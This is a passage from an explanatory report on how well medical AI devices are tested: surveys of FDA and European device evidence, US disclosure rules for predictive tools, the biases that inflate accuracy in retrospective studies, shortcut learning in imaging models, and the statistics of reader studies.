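Three of the 34 trials measured patient outcomes, which include death, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life and daily functioning. Another 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, and the remaining three measured processes such as workflow efficiency. Only nine of the 34 trials enrolled more than 500 people, and companies sponsored 32. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the trials as prospective, but their own breakdown lists four as retrospective.

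Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials, whereas the 126 cardiovascular devices have 12 trials. Percentages based on so few trials can mislead. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a co-author warns that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women, which is one trial out of three.

### Studies reported in FDA files and journals

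*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public files on 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Of these files, 505 (56%) included a report of a clinical performance study, whether or not it was a registered trial. Another 218 (24%) included a statement that the company had done no such study, and 180 (20%) contained neither.

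Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomized, and 12 were randomized trials. The files did not give the design of the remaining 259. So only 53 devices, or 6% of the full list, had a study identified as prospective in the public files.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar share among 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these, 53 (8%) had prospective data, and some of those also had retrospective data. Six devices had data from randomized trials, and three summaries reported patient outcomes. These may not be the same three that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, because this earlier survey counted vital signs as a patient outcome. The survey's search of two journal indexes found at least one paper on 272 of the devices (39%).

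Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues also surveyed 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*. Prospective validation was cited for fewer than one in five, which is consistent with the 6% and 8% figures but less precise.

The broadest recent survey of European products is *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025). It covers 173 CE-marked radiology products listed in March 2023 in the Health AI Register, an online catalogue. The survey found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of them, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020.

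The share of products with evidence beyond technical performance and accuracy rose from 18% to 31%. That evidence includes reader studies as well as studies of patients' health and of costs, so the 31% is not the share of products tested on patient outcomes.

### Why the percentages differ

The share of devices reported as clinically tested depends most on what counts as a study. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 8.6% of devices in that specialty had a formal clinical trial and 68.6% had a retrospective analysis of patient data. The combined 77% with some clinical testing is about thirty times the share of devices for which Abulibdeh and colleagues found a registered trial.

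| Survey | Products | What counted as evidence | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 FDA-authorised devices, to December 2025 | A registered trial linked to the FDA's summary | 2.5% |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 FDA-cleared devices, to July 2023 | Any peer-reviewed paper analysing the device's performance | 39% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 FDA-authorised devices, to August 2024 | Any clinical performance study in the FDA's files | 56% |
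| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 CE-marked radiology products, to March 2023 | Any peer-reviewed study of the product | 66% |
| *FDA-Cleared AI in Orthopaedic Surgery* | FDA-cleared orthopaedic devices | A formal trial or a retrospective analysis | 77% |

Windecker and colleagues would count Aidoc's test of its clot detector on 498 stored scans as a clinical study, but Abulibdeh and colleagues would include it only if Aidoc had registered it and the FDA's summary gave the identifier. Counts of published papers also differ in what they include. The 0.9% that Abulibdeh and colleagues report covers only papers from registered trials, so the other 99% of devices may still have published research. The 39% in the 691-device survey covers any peer-reviewed paper on a device's performance.

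The lists also contain different kinds of product. About a quarter of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined combine software with physical equipment, and the FDA's list includes whole scanners, while the European survey covered only software that analyses radiology images. A trial with deaths as the main outcome would make little sense for a feature that only sharpens a scan.

Papers often appear after a product goes on sale, so hospitals that buy early have to decide without that research. Antonissen and colleagues followed 85 products from 2020 to 2023, and the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. This delay may also be why the 691-device survey found papers for 32% of devices cleared since 2021 and 44% of older ones.

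### What a missing record can prove

A survey of public records can miss studies. Companies may give the FDA more data than appears in the public summary, and they also run studies they never publish. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they could not open every summary in full. Companies also write these summaries before clearance, so a trial that starts later cannot appear in them. The team separately searched journals for device names together with words such as "mortality", but its count of three comes from the 34 registered trials.

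Searching by name is unreliable too. Antonissen and colleagues added 421 papers to their earlier collection. They found 274 of them by searching PubMed, an index of medical journals, for product and company names. They found the other 147, more than a third, only by checking the register and company websites by hand. A name search can also return papers that name a product but describe an early prototype. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a narrower survey of European products, excluded studies of prototypes for this reason.

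A well-studied product can also fall short of a strict standard for evidence of patient benefit. Randomized trials of colonoscopy software have enrolled more than 23,000 people, but they mostly measured how many growths doctors found. Abulibdeh and colleagues would probably class that as an indirect measure. Their classification is reasonable, but a product that hasn't been tested on patient outcomes may still have been tested in other ways.

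Their method therefore does not fully support the title of their paper. They found three devices with outcome trials, but there may be others. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) notes that the results do not show the remaining devices to be unsafe or ineffective. The results also do not show that AI is worse than other medical technology in this respect, because the survey had no comparison group of ordinary devices.

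Hidden studies cannot explain all of the missing evidence, however. In 218 of the files, the official record states that there was no clinical study, so this was not inferred from an absence of information. A company would also have good reason to advertise a trial showing that its product saves lives, so it is unlikely that hundreds of such trials remain hidden. The European survey found no papers for a third of the products, even though it included a search of company websites.

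An earlier survey's first author told MedTech Dive that many of the devices "legally did not need" validation data, but that the lack of it could slow adoption. Hospitals cannot use a confidential study to check an advertised figure, even if it satisfies a regulator.

### What a buyer can find out

A hospital can learn from an FDA summary how many patients the company tested the tool on, where those patients came from and how the tool performed, but most summaries leave out much of this. The 691-device survey counted how many summaries included each item.

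| Item | Summaries that gave it | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 305 | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 152 | 22.0% |
| Study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias between patient groups | 60 | 8.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 43 | 6.2% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 | 4.5% |

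A hospital needs both the sensitivity and the specificity to estimate the positive predictive value (PPV) for its own patients, but more than three quarters of the summaries omit at least one. Aidoc's summary is much more informative than most because it gives the sensitivity, specificity, PPV and number of sites. Reporting has improved in some respects. Since 2021, 52% of summaries have stated whether the data were retrospective or prospective, compared with 39% before.

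Small samples limit what even a complete summary could show about subgroups of patients. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Suppose 150 of those 300 people are sick and the tool flags 90% of the sick people. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 84% to 94%. If 30 of the sick people belong to one ethnic group and the tool again flags 90%, the interval for that group runs from 74% to 97%. That result would still be worth publishing, but it could not rule out a serious weakness in that group.

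European buyers can get less information from official sources. The EU has no dedicated public list of CE-marked AI devices, as Windecker and colleagues point out, and the clinical evidence that makers submit is not public, so journal papers are often the only evidence a hospital can read. Of the 421 papers that Antonissen and colleagues added, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% were prospective.

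Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, the co-author AuntMinnie interviewed, suggests that buyers ask the company for the trial's registration number and main measure, then ask whether the patients resembled the hospital's own and whom the study excluded. Hospitals can check part of the answers against the device list and trial identifiers his team published.

### Disclosure by record-system vendors

Many predictive tools reach clinicians inside electronic health records, and some never go through FDA review. A separate federal rule has required vendors to disclose facts about these tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in some Medicare programs.

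Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required vendors of certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) calls these facts "source attributes", and many people call the set a model card. They cover who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information current.

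The rule required vendors to disclose what they knew, but it did not guarantee that a validation study existed. For certain items, the software could show that the information was unavailable, according to Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI*.

These requirements end on December 28, 2026. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the December 2025 proposal, describes a plan to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all the model-card requirements. The October 2026 final rule removes only 14 criteria, and Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) describes it as much more limited than the proposal. But the final rule still ends the model-card requirements and the duty to manage risks.

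ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the expected savings from the whole rule, so the figure does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards.

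A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article by a physician. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, so low use at the bedside was a poor measure of the cards' value.

ONC's argument about the FDA is also weak for software that the FDA does not review. In January 2026 the FDA widened the range of decision-support software that companies can sell without its authorisation. For some of those tools, the model card was the only document that federal rules required vendors to show a hospital. The card put the vendor's claims in writing, so a hospital could later compare them with its own results, though it did not prove that the tool worked.

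Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for the 31 facts in every purchase agreement and again with each update. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power and staff to do that, while a small rural hospital may have neither.

### The proposal for staged evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to build up evidence in three phases, much as drug makers do.

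| Phase | When | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before clearance | Test the device retrospectively on diverse data and report the patients' demographics |
| 1 | Around the time of clearance | Run a prospective study of at least 500 people in ordinary clinical work, measuring safety and usability |
| 2 | After clearance | Run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres, measuring patient outcomes and comparing subgroups |

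They also want the FDA to require companies to register prospective trials for class II and III devices before clearance, and want insurers to link payment to proven benefit.

Phase 0 would add little cost for companies that already test their software on stored data, because they would mainly change whom they include and what they publish. The later phases would be much more expensive. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a trial brings a company little immediate return, since investors reward clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not they improve outcomes. Software also changes quickly, so the tested version may be obsolete by the time a trial ends.

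European data give some support to the worry about delay. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new radiology products in 2020, 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. They attribute the drop partly to the EU's stricter device rules, which made certification longer and more expensive, and partly to a saturated market that put off investors. Those rules added paperwork and monitoring as well as clinical requirements, so the figures do not show how much delay came from demanding better evidence.

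The proposed sample sizes also need more justification. Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the minimum of 500 by noting that most current trials are smaller, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. At the 2.6% prevalence implied by Aidoc's summary, about 13 of 500 patients would have a clot. If the software found 12 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 67% to 99%.

Two thousand people may be too few for an outcome trial. Suppose half receive care with the tool and half without it, and 5% of those without it die. By a standard calculation, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the tool cut deaths by nearly half, to about 2.6%. Few diagnostic tools are likely to do that. A trial could use a more common outcome, or enrol many more people at greater cost.

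Requiring all three phases for every product would waste money on devices that pose little risk. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the 1,357 devices by risk class or by how independently they work, so their survey cannot show which ones most need an outcome trial. An autonomous tool that decides whether a patient sees a specialist needs one more than software that only measures organ size. Phase 2 comes after clearance, so it doesn't have to delay sales, but a company already selling its product has little reason to finish the trial unless regulators or insurers can penalise it for stopping.

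## Tests on stored patient data

Most published accuracy figures for medical AI come from retrospective studies, in which investigators run a tool on scans or records that a hospital already holds. Most of the studies in the FDA's files were also retrospective, among those whose design Windecker and colleagues could identify. This design is popular because it is cheap and fast, as investigators don't have to wait for patients to arrive. Wrong answers also harm no one, because the tool's output doesn't affect anyone's care. But several common flaws can inflate the measured accuracy, and readers can't detect them from the final percentage alone.

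### How a retrospective study works

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, a CE-marked program that looks for seven abnormalities on chest X-rays. The patients were adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria who had both a chest X-ray and a chest CT between June and December 2024. For conditions that change quickly, such as a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), the two scans had to be no more than two days apart. After exclusions, 940 patients remained.

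Radiologists next set the reference standard. They used the CT to establish what was wrong with each patient, then judged whether the abnormality could reasonably be seen on the X-ray. They did not know what the program had flagged.

Investigators who are building a model also have to split their data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 70% of patients at two of their hospitals for training, 10% for tuning, which includes deciding when to stop training, and the remaining 20% for testing. Basar and colleagues did not need to split their data because hChestXR was a finished product whose developers had not used these images.

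The researchers left the threshold at the maker's default of 0.50. They counted a flag as correct only if the program had also marked the right place on the image. Sensitivity ranged from 64% for atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) to 91% for fractures, and specificity ranged from 82% to 98%.

A test on stored patient data measures how often one version of a program, at one threshold, agrees with the reference standard on a defined set of cases. Investigators can collect enough examples of a rare disease, run competing tools on the same images, and reject a weak tool before it is used on patients. In *MammoDiff*, Nasayreh, Osman and colleagues (2026) tested an experimental mammography model on 304 stored images. They found that it missed 61 of 153 malignant cases and concluded that it was not fit for clinical use.

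### Overlap between training and test data

Data leakage means that information from the test set has reached the model during training. The simplest case is when X-rays from one patient end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then score well by recognising that patient's anatomy instead of the disease. Keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set prevents this, and Zech and colleagues did so where they had patient identifiers.

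Public datasets make leakage harder to spot. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed imaging models for COVID-19 in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* and described "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from existing collections and released under a new name. One team believed it had validated its model externally, but its test dataset contained both of the collections it had used for training.

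*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared five chest X-ray models on a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Four of the five had trained on that collection, each with a different split between training and test images, so the researchers warn that the scores there are probably too high.

Even a clean split leaves the test images very similar to the training images if both come from the same place and period. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 model on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, collected over a period that ended almost a year later.

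### Which patients enter the test set

Spectrum bias arises when the test set contains clearer cases than doctors see in practice. Suppose a tool catches 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones. If 80% of the cancers in the test set are advanced, its measured sensitivity is 88%. In a clinic where 30% of cancers are advanced, its sensitivity is about 71%.

An unsuitable comparison group can distort results just as much. Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 COVID-19 papers they examined in detail used a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five for their non-COVID group. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could do well by telling adults from children.

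Enriched test sets are a milder problem. In *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, for example, half of the 2,000 images showed a collapsed lung. That raises the positive predictive value, but if the added cases are typical, anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can adjust it for a lower prevalence. This adjustment isn't possible if investigators picked unusually obvious cases.

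Verification bias comes from the reference standard, the definitive test that establishes a patient's true condition. Investigators can count only patients who had that test, and doctors tend to order it for people who already look ill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and a tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Every patient it flags gets a CT, but only one in ten of the others does.

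| | All 1,000 patients | Patients who had a CT |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Sick and not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Well and flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Well and not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 80 ÷ 82 = 97.6% |
| Specificity | 810 ÷ 900 = 90% | 81 ÷ 171 = 47.4% |

The tool appears to miss almost nobody because 18 of the 20 people it missed never had a CT. Its specificity looks far worse than it is, but a company that advertised only the sensitivity would still benefit from the bias. If doctors had chosen the unflagged patients for CT at random, investigators could multiply that group by ten and recover the true figures, but in practice doctors choose the patients who worry them.

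In a study of stored data, doctors ordered the CT scans before anyone ran the tool, so its flags did not affect who was scanned. Some bias is still likely because doctors and software respond to many of the same signs. Basar and colleagues warn that their patients, who had all needed a CT, may have been sicker or more complicated than most people who have a chest X-ray. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* has the same limitation.

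Research on thyroid nodules shows how strong this selection can be. *Diagnostic performance of ultrasound characteristics-based artificial intelligence models for thyroid nodules* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies, 26 of them retrospective. All 28 used biopsy or surgery as the reference standard, which leaves out people whose nodules looked too harmless to biopsy or remove. The share of nodules that were cancerous ranged from 10% to 78% across the studies. Measured accuracy was higher in patients who had had surgery and in samples with more cancer. Selection may explain that pattern, although the studies also tested different models.

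### Labels, thresholds and discarded cases

Large datasets contain labelling mistakes. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected images from two public chest X-ray collections and found, among other errors, a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*).

Random mistakes in the labels usually make a tool look worse than it is. For example, if ten of 1,000 people are sick and 1% of the well people are wrongly labelled as sick, a perfect tool will appear to miss about half of the sick people.

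Circular labels can inflate a model's measured accuracy. In four of the COVID-19 studies, according to Roberts and colleagues, the investigators had decided who was infected from the same images the model would later analyse. A model can then score highly by agreeing with the person who read the image, even if both are wrong about the infection.

Choosing the threshold on the test data also makes a tool look more accurate than it is, because investigators can pick whichever threshold happened to work best on those patients. The sensitivity and specificity of a program that assigns scores at random should add up to 100%. If investigators test it on 20 sick and 20 well people and then choose the best threshold, the two will add up to about 117% on average. With 200 people in each group the figure is 106%, so the problem is worst in small studies. Most of the COVID-19 papers reported sensitivity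 and specificity on test data without stating the threshold. Roberts and colleagues remark that this omission would get a 510(k) application rejected.

Zech and colleagues reset their threshold on every test set to get 95% sensitivity. They explained that this simulated a screening programme, but it means their sensitivity figures can't show how a fixed threshold would perform at a new hospital.

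Investigators also exclude cases that are hard to read. Basar and colleagues excluded 68 patients because the X-ray or the CT was incomplete or technically inadequate. The program found visible fluid around the lung in 84% of the 197 remaining patients who had it. If fluid was equally common among the 68 excluded patients and the program had missed every case, its sensitivity would drop to 79%. The true effect is probably smaller, partly because some of the faulty scans may have been CTs. A hospital can't exclude such patients, so it needs to know how often a tool fails to give a usable answer.

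### Shortcut learning

A model can also reach the right answer for a reason unrelated to the disease. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that happens to accompany a diagnosis in the training data, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays.

In a classic study, Zech and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH's hospital, and also tested them on images from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A separate model correctly identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the model could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image without the token.

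Knowing which hospital an image came from was enough to get a high score. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image gave an AUROC of 0.861. The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana.

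The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at those two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the more accurate the model was at the hospitals it was trained on and the less accurate it was elsewhere. This experiment is stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy between hospitals that the model relied on which hospital an image came from, because the drop could have other causes. For example, Mount Sinai's labels used a looser standard for pneumonia, and Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.

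Shortcuts exist within a single hospital too. At Mount Sinai, a model could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; final version 2021) examined a setting that favoured shortcuts even more. Many COVID-19 models had been trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers trained models in the same way and found that they lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals, and that simpler models did no better.

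To find out what the models were using, the researchers edited the images. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The model's estimated odds of infection rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds.

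External validation does not always detect that a model is relying on clues other than signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If sicker patients everywhere have their X-rays taken from the front because they cannot stand, a model can use the angle as a clue and still pass an external test.

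Treatment also leaves clues in the images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier model that had an AUROC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them, even though patients without a drain are the ones who still need a diagnosis.

### Whether current models still use shortcuts

Shortcuts remain common in the models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026, but the size of their effect varies. Pedersen and colleagues found that MedCLIP, a model trained on both medical images and text, detected collapsed lungs only slightly better with drains (AUROC 0.840) than without (0.812). They still saw signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer. Their data are inconclusive, because three of the five "no drain" images they checked did show a drain.

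Cooke and colleagues used an image generator to add one disease at a time to real X-rays, then ran several chest X-ray models on the edited images. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, also changed the predicted chance of a hernia. Ark+, a recent foundation model, relied on such shortcuts least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the tested conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles.

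Some of these increases may be legitimate. When the researchers asked the generator for a different disease, it often enlarged the heart too, so a model that then reported an enlarged heart was right. The researchers also trained a model on both real and edited images, which reduced the shortcuts and improved its AUROC for most conditions at outside hospitals. However, the retrained model tended to make a new mistake, underestimating one disease when another was present.

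Models that answer written questions about images can take a different shortcut and ignore the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A model that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the image. One of those two answered yes to every question.

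Four of the eight systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the researchers substituted another patient's X-ray that showed the opposite finding. All eight were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial models.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in six sets of medical image questions. Cues in the wording of the answers, the clinical text or writing on the image could point to the correct choice. The paper stresses that models may still use the image.

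In pathology, where models analyse microscope images of tissue, researchers dispute what counts as proof of a shortcut. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it tested strongly encoded which medical centre a sample came from. According to a summary of the study in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), investigators could predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy from the internal representation of every model but one.

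*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) objects that such information can be present in a model without influencing its diagnoses. Differences between hospitals may also reflect real differences in how ill their patients are, so removing all information about the hospital could discard something useful. The objection is sound, but the study of ten models also traced errors in cancer classification to confusion with other samples from the same centre. To address the problem, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models to make them less sensitive to differences between hospitals.

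### The COVID-19 imaging models

In 2020, many research teams tried to build models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues searched for every paper released between January 1 and October 3 of that year that described such a model.

| Stage of the review | Papers |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Eligible after reading the full text | 319 |
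| Described well enough to assess in detail | 61 |
| Model fit for clinical use | 0 |

The version published in 2021 reviews 62 papers in detail and reaches the same verdict. Most of the 2,212 search results were not eligible, so the review did not find that 2,212 models had failed. The reviewers excluded another 258 papers for not describing their methods fully enough, which they say was not a judgement on the models themselves.

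Reported accuracy for the best-performing types of X-ray model ranged from 88% to 99%, but 54 of the 61 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the risk in the other seven was unclear. Forty-seven reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data. About half the papers used public datasets, some of which let anyone upload an image, with no assurance that the patient had COVID-19. Images taken from journal articles probably over-represented severe or unusual cases.

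Models based on other patient data fared little better. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) began a review in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* and updated it as new models appeared. One version covered 145 models. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, the review found the 50 that predicted how severe the illness would become to be "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic".

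A study with a high risk of bias cannot establish whether its model is accurate, so some of these models may still have been accurate. Roberts and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the urgency of the pandemic, which led teams to use whatever images they could get.

### How well stored data can predict results in new patients

Most of these flaws come from how investigators select and handle the data. A careful team can avoid many of them by including consecutive patients, using one hospital's data only for testing, setting the threshold beforehand and counting unreadable scans as failures. Defenders of retrospective studies can reasonably argue that a test done this way should predict how a tool will perform on new patients.

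The experiment by Zech and colleagues gives this argument some support. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the model did almost as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. Removing this one source of bias was enough to make the internal result a good guide to the external one. However, the Indiana images were also stored data, and the confidence interval for the AUROC on them was wide, from 0.645 to 0.819.

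In the thyroid review, Zhan and colleagues found that prospective studies had higher accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect if retrospective studies always exaggerated accuracy. Sensitivity was 91% and 95% in the two prospective studies, compared with 89% for all 28 studies together, and specificity was 94% and 88%, compared with 84%.

This evidence is weak because it comes from only two studies, which tested different tools from the retrospective ones. They also counted only nodules that doctors had biopsied or removed, and more than half of those were cancerous. Planning a study in advance does not remove verification bias if most patients still never get the definitive test.

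Researchers could directly test how well stored data measures a tool's accuracy by keeping the tool's version and threshold fixed and comparing its accuracy on a hospital's stored cases with its accuracy on the next patients to arrive. Close agreement would justify more trust in stored data.

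## Reader studies: clinicians with and without the tool

A test on stored data measures the software alone, but most diagnostic tools only advise a clinician, who may overlook a correct flag or accept a wrong one. Reader studies measure how much the tool's advice changes clinicians' accuracy.

### How investigators set up the comparison

Reader studies usually have a multi-reader multi-case design, in which several clinicians (the readers) each judge every case with and without the tool. Investigators check the answers against a reference standard. Each reader is their own control, so differences in skill between readers don't distort the comparison of aided and unaided readings.

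This pairing also reduces the number of readings a study needs. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives the example of radiologists looking for a tear in the aorta on two kinds of MRI. Eight readers who each judge 134 cases both ways have the same chance of detecting a difference as 20 readers who each judge 135 cases one way only. The paired study takes 2,144 readings and the unpaired one takes 2,700.

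In a crossover study, each reader judges half the cases with the tool and half without it, then judges them all again with the conditions swapped. Readers may remember scans they have already seen, so they take a break of several weeks (the washout) between the two sessions. In a sequential study, the reader gives an unaided answer, sees the tool's output straight away and may revise the answer. This design is quicker and suits tools that clinicians consult after forming their own opinion. But some of the gain may come from looking twice, and a reader who knows help is coming may take less care the first time.

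Readers often score how likely disease is, which yields an AUROC, and also make a yes-or-no decision, which yields sensitivity and specificity. A tool can affect these measures differently. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the tool raised the AUROC modestly but did not significantly change the accuracy of readers' decisions.

### Why the analysis must count readers as well as cases

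The clinicians in a reader study are a sample, just as the patients are, and another group might gain more or less from the tool. A company that wants to claim its tool helps radiologists in general has to allow for both kinds of variation. The Obuchowski–Rockette method, one of the most widely used, starts from this model:

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ̂ᵢⱼ is the measured accuracy of reader j in condition i (with or without the tool), and μ is the overall average. Investigators want to know τᵢ, the effect of the condition. Rⱼ is the reader's general skill, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much the tool's effect on that reader differs from its average effect. The error, εᵢⱼ, comes from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's inconsistency.

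The errors are correlated because everyone judges the same cases, and one very difficult scan can lower several readers' results at once. The model calls the covariance between two readers' errors Cov₂ if both are working in the same condition and Cov₃ if one has the tool and the other does not. For a comparison of two conditions, the standard error of the average gain works out as

Standard error = √[s² ÷ r + 2 × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

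where r is the number of readers and s is the standard deviation of their individual gains. If Cov₂ − Cov₃ comes out negative, the method sets it to zero. Adding cases reduces the second term and part of the first. It can't remove real differences in how much the tool helps each reader, which only average out with more readers.

In the aorta example, a study with eight readers would need 134 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC difference of 0.05. With five readers it would need 213, and with three readers even 2,000 would not be enough. If the conclusions applied only to the five radiologists in the study, 126 cases would be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about clinicians in general.

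### A worked example with three pathologists

Retamero, Gulturk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested software that highlights possible breast cancer in lymph nodes. Three pathologists judged 167 slides, 69 of them cancerous, with and without the software, with a three-week break between readings. Mean sensitivity rose from 81.2% to 93.2% with the software, but the p-value was 0.09, as Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) note in *High Time for Pathology AI*. A tool with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time, which is above the usual cut-off of 5%.

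Two of the pathologists improved from 74.5% to 93.5%. If those figures are the pair's averages, the third must have fallen from about 95% to about 93%, a difference of one or two slides.

If the two who improved gained 19 points each, the three gains are 19, 19 and −2, with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 12.1. Leaving out the covariance term, the standard error is 12.1 ÷ √3 = 7.0 points, so the average gain is 1.7 standard errors above zero. On a normal curve, that gives a p-value of about 0.09, the same as the published figure, though the match may be a coincidence.

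Even that calculation overstates the precision, because three readers are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably. The Obuchowski–Rockette method allows for this by using a distribution with wider tails. With the covariance term again left out, it would give a p-value of about 0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −18 to 42 points.

Treating the three pathologists' 207 readings of cancerous slides in each condition as independent would wrongly reverse this conclusion, giving a p-value of about 0.0002. The study has only three readers, and the main uncertainty is whether a typical pathologist resembles the two who improved or the one who had little room to improve. More slides would not resolve that, but ten readers with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to roughly 3 to 21 points.

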